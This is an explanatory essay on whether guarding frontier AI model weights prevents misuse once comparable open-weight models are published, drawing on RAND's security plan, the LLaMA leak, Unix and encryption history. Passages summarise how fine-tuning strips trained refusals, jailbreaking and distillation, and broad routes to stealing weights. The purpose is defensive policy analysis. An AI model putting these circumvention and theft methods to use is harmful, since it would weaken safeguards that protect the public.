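# What guarding model weights can and cannot prevent when open-weight models are widely published

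## What model weights are and why companies guard them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with the weights, a small amount of code and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Others, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, put their weights online for anyone to download. The first group guards its weights against theft, but critics doubt that this does much good while the second group keeps publishing models that are nearly as capable.

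### From training run to file

A language model splits text into tokens (pieces of words, roughly four tokens to every three words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers. In each layer, the model multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and adds up the results. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

Before training the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training program compares the predictions with real text, measures the error $L$, and shifts every weight $w$ a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

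$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The fraction is the rate at which the error grows as that one weight grows, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, typically by the same rule. Because it starts from the finished weights, someone who has them can change the model's behaviour for a tiny part of what the model cost to make.

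Developing a leading AI model is expensive. In its plan for securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures cover only the training of the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which about $500 million went into the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Budgets are now much larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that sum covers more than training.

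Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing. In July 2026 Moonshot AI published a model with 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a four-bit storage format, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on the day of release that the download was 1.56 terabytes. That takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

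Running a model this size is harder than downloading it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI uses, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Few people own such a machine, but others can pay a host to run the model for them. Willison counted seven providers already offering K3, most of them at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. A criminal who uses one of these hosts is again relying on somebody else's service, and the host could monitor or ban them. The model's size therefore somewhat limits private misuse, at least until smaller models reach the same ability.

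### What a holder of the weights can do

A customer of a hosted model sends requests to the provider and gets answers back. This arrangement gives the provider options that it would permanently lose by publishing the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists them: the provider can detect and disrupt misuse, improve its safeguards as people find holes in them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model.

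Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without being monitored, fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with other models and pass it on. Much of this is useful. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention adapting models to minority languages and medical note-taking, and keeping sensitive data off other companies' servers. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights.

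The same freedom lets a holder strip out the safeguards. Filters and misuse detectors are separate programs that the provider runs around the model, so a holder can leave them off. The developer trains refusals into the weights, but a holder can train them out again with examples of compliance. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

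Closed models are not safe by default. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that users also "jailbreak" closed models with prompts, and that some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to weaken the safeguards. But a closed model's provider can respond if it notices the misuse. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and deleting the original from one website does not remove copies held elsewhere.

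### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term requires more than downloadable weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, an open-source AI system must come with its code, its parameters, and either the training data or, where the law forbids sharing it, a detailed description of that data, all under terms that let people use, change and share the system. OLMo and Pythia, two models from research groups, passed the organisation's trial review, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although anyone could download both.

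Kimi K3 is open-weight in this sense. Its licence requires a business that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once group revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Moonshot does not call the model open source.

Whether a developer publishes its code and training data along with the weights hardly matters for misuse, because a criminal needs the weights and not the training data. Licence terms are weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence. Published code and data matter more to a competitor who wants to build the next model, since they show how the developer built its model.

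### Three reasons to guard weights

Companies and governments tend to give their reasons for security together. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists intellectual property, technological leadership and the safe handling of dangerous capabilities in a single sentence. These reasons are worth separating because guarding weights can serve one and do nothing for another.

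The commercial reason is to protect an investment. A company that has paid for years of experiments does not want a rival to sell the result. Guarding works here if nobody else gets the file. (The file may still lose value, since a free model of similar quality pushes prices down whether or not anyone stole anything.)

A company or a country may also want to stay ahead of its rivals. Its lead depends on having the best current model, so older capabilities can spread without ending it as long as the leader keeps improving. Theft is a serious threat because a rival who takes the newest weights catches up immediately.

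Preventing misuse is a different goal. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes targets that move with the frontier from "fixed-capability targets", such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. That ability remains dangerous after better models come out. To keep it from criminals, a society has to keep every model with that ability, whoever made it, out of their hands or at least behind working safeguards.

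Keeping a model's weights private does not always keep similar capabilities from becoming public, as a case from 2026 shows. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February without publishing its weights. In June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. AISI gave both models 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding flaws in software and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and safeguards barely hindered the testers. On longer simulated break-ins, GLM-5.2 got only as far as an older Anthropic model, though AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

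Anthropic's investment was safe in that it could still sell Opus 4.6, but the model now had a cheaper competitor. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Anthropic also kept its lead, because by then it had a much stronger hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview. But anyone with the hardware could now get roughly Opus 4.6's skill at short hacking tasks without a provider monitoring them, and better security on Anthropic's servers would not have changed that.

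### How a capability spreads

A capability can get from one developer to everyone else by four routes:

- Somebody steals or leaks the weights, and the recipient gets the whole model for little more than the price of running it.
- Another developer trains a model of similar ability and publishes its weights.
- A competitor works out the methods from papers, rumours, talkative employees or the bare knowledge that something is possible, and trains its own model with them.
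- A competitor puts a great many questions to a closed model through its ordinary service and trains its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

The routes can join up. A developer that publishes a model may have got there by reproduction, by distillation or by both.

Securing the weights closes the first route and leaves the others mostly open, but there are still good reasons to start there. RAND observes that a frontier model takes up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize its architecture, and that very few uses of a model require full access to the weights file. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, also thinks weights are a good thing to protect, although theft is hard to stop. Methods are much harder to keep secret, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways they can leak, including conference talks and casual conversation.

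It is hard to say how often model weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, while RAND had already counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The lack of confirmed thefts might mean that the guarding works, or that successful thieves keep quiet.

The case that followers can save money by the other routes is stronger, but the evidence for it is also thin. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from the leaders should be able to skip much of the search and put a larger share of its computing into final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. The Chinese company MiniMax fits it, with a share of about 23 per cent against OpenAI's 10, but Z.ai, at 12 per cent, does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

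### The claim and the reply

The critics argue that dangerous capabilities would spread even if no frontier company's weights were ever stolen or leaked, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate held, a capability that cost $100 million in computing to train would cost about $12.5 million two years later and less than $2 million after four, even with no improvement in chips.

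Controls on nuclear weapons could restrict enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to do without. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and in their view capable adversaries can match the frontier within months. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as more developers reach the frontier. Any one of those developers can defeat the controls by publishing its model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

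On this view, guarding weights protects the company's property but does not stop the technology from spreading. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight releases, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for such restrictions to keep growing, and they warn that a society relying on a single barrier will be badly prepared when it fails. Alec Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* (2025), draws a blunter conclusion from the history of the Unix operating system.

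The best reply to this argument is that most of it is right, but guarding weights is still worthwhile. Toner agrees that containment cannot last, but she values the gap between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first freely available one, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". AISI speaks of preparation time. During the gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Software companies can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their own code, and governments can tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that extra time can help defenders more than attackers.

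Theft could take that time away. If someone stole a new model's weights and posted them in its first week, there would be next to no gap, and the stolen model would be one of the most capable in existence. (A government that stole the weights and kept them to itself would gain on the leader without arming ordinary criminals, so the harm would fall mainly on the second aim.)

This also limits what guarding can achieve. If thieves would otherwise have released the weights at time $t_{\text{theft}}$, and another developer publishes an equally capable model at time $t_{\text{open}}$, then guarding the weights gains the public at most $t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{theft}}$ of extra time. Even perfect security cannot extend this period, because $t_{\text{open}}$ depends on the other developer. If no thief would have both stolen and published the weights, the extra security gained the public no time,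 though it may still have benefited the company.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that restricted access gives defenders a real head start, but that they could easily waste it. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than repairing them, and many hospitals and water utilities lack the staff to put new tools to work. Restricting access also delays beneficial uses and makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers say about their models. Toner adds that if AI advances fast enough, several dangers could arrive together, and the delay might be too short to prepare for any of them.

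## Unix, encryption and LLaMA: earlier attempts to keep software from spreading

Muffett published his essay against securing model weights on 30 January 2025, in reply to RAND's plan. He accepts the plan as security advice and would protect a company's strategy papers or staff records in much the same way. But he thinks it is useless for frontier models because the technology will spread whether or not anyone steals the files. Brundage answers a different worry, that of the "security doomers", who believe that developers cannot stop theft by a sophisticated state, or could do so only by slowing their research too much.

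His main evidence is Unix, an operating system (the program that manages a computer and runs its other programs) owned by the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed its source code, the text that programmers write and modify, for research. AT&T supplied the code under severe legal restrictions, which Muffett says people largely ignored. By his account this lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux became a credible replacement that anyone could read, change and copy. The companies selling Unix were slow to compete with Linux, and most of their products disappeared or survived only in niche markets.

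Muffett expects model weights to spread as Unix did, only faster. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA became the first AI model from a large company to be leaked. Less than two years later, he writes, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 PCs. He also mentions the failed attempts to control encryption and the copying of music and films.

### Unix

Muffett is right about the outcome, but AT&T was less strict at first than he suggests. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes the licence that a Dutch university received in December 1974. The university paid a $150 administrative fee and no royalties. It could use Unix freely for teaching and research, but it could not disclose the code, or the "methods and concepts" in it, to outsiders. Restricting the concepts was odd, because they had already appeared in a journal.

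AT&T licensed its Unix source code to universities for next to nothing. The usual explanation, which Cook repeats in *Why AT&T licensed UNIX to universities* (2010), is that AT&T had a telephone monopoly and its agreement with the government barred it from selling software. *The Business Evolution of the Unix System*, an insider's account, disputes this and says the agreement did not deal with software at all.

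John Lions, a professor in Australia, printed the code of Unix's sixth edition with a commentary for his students. Officially only licensees could have his books, according to Linux Today's *Code critic*, but programmers elsewhere photocopied them for years. AT&T grew more worried about trade secrets and had tightened its license terms by the seventh edition.

Copying alone would have left AT&T with a legal claim against every user, but the University of California at Berkeley got around that by replacing AT&T's code with its own. *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999) recounts that Bob Fabry, a Berkeley professor, heard the first paper on Unix in November 1973 and wanted the system for the university. Over the following years, Berkeley's programmers wrote many additions, which they distributed as BSD. In a court brief, the Regents of the University of California (1993) quote AT&T's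 licensing arm as taking "no position" on Berkeley's software so long as it contained none of AT&T's proprietary material. So the programmers spent eighteen months replacing what was left of AT&T's code, according to the Online Archive of California, and in 1991 they released a system in which all but six files were free of it.

A small company called BSDI turned this release into a product and offered the source code for $1,000. *Unix pioneer ends BSD research* gives the price of AT&T's version as $100,000. Unix System Laboratories, the AT&T subsidiary that controlled Unix, sued BSDI in 1992 and later the university. By the university's count, the subsidiary could identify similarities in only 30 files, containing less than 1 per cent of the release's 1.7 million lines.

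The lawsuit did slow BSDI down. Tech Monitor reports that court restrictions had kept it from distributing even test copies for several months. But on 3 March 1993 the judge refused to block sales, and BSDI (1993) announced that he had reaffirmed the decision on 30 March. The parties settled in January 1994. According to McKusick's *Twenty Years of Berkeley*, Berkeley removed three of 18,000 files and added copyright notices to about 70 others, which people could still copy freely.

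Linus Torvalds, a student in Finland, started writing Linux in 1991. He did not need AT&T's code, because in 1983 AT&T had published a definition of how programs interact with Unix, and an independent standard had followed. These were meant to let software run on every variant of Unix, but they also let anyone with enough skill and patience write a new system to match. EFF's *Unix and Adversarial Interoperability* (2020) counts Android, iOS, macOS and Chrome OS among today's variants of Unix.

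AT&T's restrictions could not stop Unix-like systems from spreading, but they were still worth a good deal to the company. Until free replacements matured, they let its subsidiary charge a hundred times what BSDI asked.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s US law treated encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. The government feared that foreign states and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies. Encryption is a closer parallel to dangerous AI than Unix is, because the government restricted it to prevent harmful use rather than to protect a product.

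In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Users soon put it on the internet, and it spread abroad almost immediately. US Customs opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The export rules covered electronic copies but not printed ones, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe could legally scan the printed code of a later version and rebuild the program.

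Some of the knowledge that the export rules restricted came from outside the United States. From 1992, PGP used a cipher that two researchers in Zurich had designed, so the rules were restricting the export to Europe of a method developed there.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Companies could now export strong encryption after a review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government.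 The case therefore left no binding appeals ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

The controls had some effect while they lasted. Companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape and others shipped a weak version abroad and a strong one at home. A 40-bit key has

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

possible values, few enough to try one by one. In 1995 a French student did so in about eight days on borrowed computers. A 128-bit key has $2^{88}$ times as many values, far too many to search. Millions of foreign customers thus had worse protection for several years, while anyone with something serious to hide could download PGP. The rules worked on companies that had assets to lose and hardly at all on a free program with no seller.

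### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics chip, and that the largest model was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind.

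Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it would decide case by case, and a noncommercial licence would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". But successful applicants got the files themselves, to keep on their own computers.

About a week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Guzman's *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) records that by 8 March people were arguing over whether AI research should be open at all.

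Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) targeted one GitHub project that helped people download LLaMA, but because users had made so many copies of the project, GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories. The takedowns made LLaMA harder to find on respectable sites but did not affect the torrent.

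People were already building on the model by then. On 13 March a group at Stanford presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions in the manner of ChatGPT. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe the method. They took 175 examples of instructions and answers that people had written, and used them to prompt text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's closed models, to produce 52,000 more. That cost less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight chips, for less than $100. When five of them compared answers without knowing which model had written which, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model 89. (The test was small and covered single requests only, and Alpaca made up facts more often than they would have liked.)

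The Stanford group published its data and code but withheld the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that a Stanford graduate soon put a spinoff online anyway, and that it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They called it predictable and asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done to keep them from spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. As an example of the risk, they said that LLaMA wrote a note from someone posing as a son in need of money, which ChatGPT had refused to write. They conceded that the full extent of misuse was not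 yet known. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that some experts saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI, and that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

On 18 July 2023, less than five months after announcing the first LLaMA, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free for research and most commercial uses. Llama 2 was a better model than the one that had leaked. The company said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model, and argued that publishing was safer because many outsiders could find and fix problems.

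### What guarding the first LLaMA could have changed

We can learn little from the leak about how well a company can guard weights, because Meta had sent them to many people and relied on their promises. To guard the weights, Meta would have had to keep the files in house and let researchers send requests to the model, as the senators suggested. If Meta had done this and nobody had broken in, how long would the public have waited for an equally good model?

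An alternative to the smallest LLaMA model that allowed commercial use appeared after about nine weeks. According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, MosaicML trained the model from scratch in nine and a half days for about $200,000 and judged it equal to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Willison's *5th May 2023* confirms that its weights were available that day under a licence that allowed commercial use.

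Meta's paper had made this kind of copying much easier, because Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available data, listed the mixture, and gave the main training settings. In April Together AI announced a 1.2-trillion-token reconstruction of the training data and compared the moment to the arrival of Linux. A week later, Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) set out the next goal of retraining the whole LLaMA family under an open licence, which, like reconstructing the data, did not require the leaked weights.

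A replacement for the largest LLaMA would have cost more. Its final training run took 1,022,362 chip-hours, against 82,432 for the smallest. If costs grew in proportion, MosaicML's $200,000 would become

$$\$200{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}022{,}362}{82{,}432} \approx \$2.5 \text{ million}.$$

This figure is rough, since larger runs bring extra engineering problems, but many companies could have paid it. Someone following the published recipe could also skip experiments that the original team had to run. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The four final runs used 777 of these, or 29 per cent, and much of the rest presumably went into such experiments.

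Nobody had to pay for a replacement, because Llama 2 arrived about twenty weeks after the leak. If the other dates had stayed the same, perfect security would have delayed public access to comparable models by nine to twenty weeks, depending on their size. But without the leak the substitutes might have come later, because excitement over the leaked weights may have drawn people and money into open models and perhaps encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2.

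It is unclear how anyone would have used the extra weeks. The senators worried mostly about spam, fraud and abusive content, but a few weaker language models were already free to download, and criminals wrote fraudulent letters long before those models existed. Better security would have spared Meta embarrassment and perhaps delayed some scams.

### How far the comparison goes

Muffett's comparison works best where someone can build a substitute without taking anything from the owner. Unix System Laboratories could sue over copied code but had no claim on Linux, which Torvalds wrote himself. Meta could likewise ask GitHub to remove copies of LLaMA, but not the independently trained MPT-7B. In both cases, enough of the design was public for outsiders to work from. Substitutes have so far appeared much faster in AI than in the older cases. Linux became a serious rival to Unix about twenty years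 after the first university licences for Unix, while LLaMA's smallest model had a serious rival in nine weeks.

Building a substitute for a guarded model, though, takes far more hardware than building one for Unix did. Torvalds started Linux on a personal computer, and volunteers around the world could each write a piece of it in their spare time. Training the largest LLaMA used 2,048 specialised chips for about 21 days, and frontier models now need far more. Muffett's $1,500 PCs can run a finished model, if slowly, but they don't help someone who has to train one. A shortage of chips can therefore keep the number of possible publishers small, as it never did for Unix or PGP. But one publisher is enough to make a substitute widely available, and in 2023 Meta had the chips and chose to publish.

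AI companies can also keep a model on their own servers and let people use it there, an option that AT&T and the encryption companies mostly lacked. Programmers could not do research on Unix without its source code, and an encryption program is of little use if you have to send your secrets to somebody else's computer. A hosted model avoids both problems. It also leaves a government with a company to regulate, as the US government tried to do with its 2026 export order on Anthropic's models. Meta gave up this option when it sent out LLaMA's weights. It had a reason to, since some research needs the weights, just as some research needed the Unix source code.

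Some of a model's abilities can be copied even if its weights never leave the server. Alpaca is an early example. OpenAI never released the weights of text-davinci-003, and its terms forbade customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. The Stanford group nevertheless used distillation to make a much smaller model imitate text-davinci-003 on simple requests. The group cited OpenAI's terms as one reason for banning commercial use of Alpaca. Its test of Alpaca was too easy to show how much of a frontier model's harder skills someone could copy this way.

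The comparison is weakest on misuse. When Unix spread, AT&T lost sales and nearly everyone else gained. Muffett's advice to give the technology away and out-innovate the competition makes sense for a company in AT&T's position, but it doesn't help a government deal with a model that helps criminals hack hospitals. Encryption is a closer comparison because officials feared that criminals and spies would use it. But PGP users mainly protected their own messages, whereas people can use a hacking model to protect their own software or break into someone else's.

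The two aims also call for different measures of success. Muffett looks at the final outcome, and a company that wants to own a technology forever should too. For preventing misuse, the length of the delay also matters. A nine-week delay would have made little difference with LLaMA, but with a model that finds flaws in widely used software, it could be long enough to repair some of the worst flaws.

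## RAND's plan for securing model weights

Meta lost control of LLaMA after giving the files to researchers. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can still lose them if someone breaks in or bribes an employee. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, describes how to prevent such thefts. Muffett later called the plan pointless. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts, nearly half of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defines five security levels, each tied to a class of attacker.

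### How someone might steal weights

The plan lists 38 ways to get at the weights. Some are everyday crime, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others take more patience or force, such as getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, or breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against an AI company. Some are inexpensive; for example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

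RAND asked its experts to score each attack method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with it in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Eight methods scored 1 for all the weaker attackers but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may not be protected against those eight. The scores may be too low, since most advanced state operations never become public.

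Strong defences against one method of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. Flawless software won't protect the weights if an engineer takes a bribe or the company has forgotten a copy on a less secure machine.

Two of the 38 methods, distillation and model extraction, do not require the file. In model extraction, the attacker reconstructs the weights from the model's answers. RAND's plan includes some measures against these methods, such as limiting how many requests one account can make, but most of it is about protecting the file.

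### The five levels

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption whenever they move, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, access only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
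| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

SL3 is the first level at which a company protects the weights from its own staff. Researchers run the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive steps need approval from more than one person.

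To reach SL4, the company must stop relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It puts specialised hardware at every connection to the weights, bans personal devices nearby, and vets its investors. It also adopts confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but it was not ready for production in 2024.

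At SL5, weights that are not being used to serve customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Engineers may not plug in an external device even to repair an urgent fault. The company makes its own software and hardware or buys from extremely reliable suppliers. Serving customers at this level would require devices that nobody has developed yet.

The limits on outgoing data show why such measures are attractive and why they are hard to live with. If the weights take up $S$ bytes and the connections out of the data centre carry at most $r$ bytes per second, a thief using them needs at least

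$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

seconds. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about six months to leave at 100 kilobytes per second, which is still enough for some 25,000 tokens of ordinary text every second. A research team could work within that limit. But a public service that sends out a million tokens per second needs about 4 megabytes per second, and at that rate the whole file could get out in four and a half days. This may be part of the reason why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

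RAND does not estimate how much these measures would slow a company down. It expects SL4 to require much bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below, and some SL5 measures to take years. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would likely require help from national security agencies. The experts also disagreed about what the top levels require. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The table is therefore much less certain for the higher levels than for the lower ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to turn SL5 into a detailed standard for AI data centres, with productivity as one of its design goals.

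### Whether the security is worth its cost

Brundage accepts most of what the security doomers say about the drawbacks of tighter security. If fewer employees have access to the weights, some of those who lose it can contribute less. If a company divides up knowledge of its methods, fewer people look at each problem. Researchers who find the rules unbearable can join a nearby competitor. Companies cannot require everyone to have a security clearance, as the weapons laboratories do, because too many of their key people are not American citizens. When he wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved a company's speed would have been untenable.

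He also explains why companies left to themselves will spend too little on security. If someone steals a model and the public never finds out, the theft may not hurt the company at all, even though it harms the company's users and national security.

He proposes giving up on keeping most methods secret and concentrating on protecting the weights very well. He compares the weights to the private keys that secure internet connections depend on. Stealing and misusing one of these keys could be worth billions of dollars, yet the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

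The comparison with private keys is encouraging but a little too optimistic, because a private key is tiny and can sit in a vault, while a popular model's weights have to be in the memory of every group of chips that runs it for customers. Brundage thinks good hardware and software design can make up for much of this difference, and he wants governments to help pay for it. His priorities include confidential computing and a set of free, well-documented designs for letting people use a model without being able to take it, so that each company doesn't have to invent its own.

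Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it, which does not require perfect security. By that standard, a model needs less protection as it ages and becomes cheaper to recreate. The Stuxnet attack, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A state has little reason to spend that much on weights it could reproduce for a tenth of the price, unless it is in a hurry. Brundage can therefore accept the critics' point about falling training costs, which is partly an argument about how long to guard a model. He does not want to restrict access to every AI system, and he welcomes the publication of some models.

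### What the companies say

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file with Claude's weights. He said the company cared much more about non-proliferation, meaning keeping powerful AI away from people who would misuse it, than about guarding valuable intellectual property. He agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told the same outlet that it was "too late" to worry about leaks because people already knew how to train models.

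Outsiders cannot check Clinton's account of the company's motives, and securing the weights would serve either motive. Anthropic's safety policy offers some support for his account because it ties stronger security to a model's potential for catastrophic harm, not its price. But the newest models tend to be both the most valuable and the most dangerous, so the two motives are hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of its stricter ASL-3 standard, for Claude Opus 4. The main worry was biological weapons, and Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, before it had established whether the model was dangerous enough to require it.

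Anthropic says ASL-3 involves more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, employees' computers run only approved programs, and the company has begun to limit the flow of data out of the places where the weights are stored. These controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Attacks by states are out of scope unless they use known techniques. In the same month, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders. ASL-3 therefore has similar aims to RAND's SL3 but covers fewer insider threats, and it falls far short of SL5.

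When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that division. According to Brundage, some companies admit that they cannot yet stop sophisticated state attackers but say they are working towards it, while others are not trying to stop them.

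In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did so mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale also linked the delay to weight theft, and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors and affect revenue.

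Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A rough calculation shows how much extra security such a delay has to buy. Let $L$ be a company's lead over a rival that might steal its weights, $d$ the delay, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the chances of theft without and with the extra security. If a theft would wipe out the lead, and the rival does not slow down as well, the delay increases the expected lead when

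$$(1-p_1)(L-d) > (1-p_0)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p_0 - p_1 > (1-p_1)\frac{d}{L}.$$

To justify a six-week delay when the lead is 26 to 52 weeks, the chance of theft has to fall by roughly 12 to 23 percentage points, or somewhat less if theft remains likely even afterwards. That is a large reduction for six weeks of work. But the improvements will also protect later models, and part of the time is for alignment. A company that worries about misuse also has reasons besides its lead to prevent theft.

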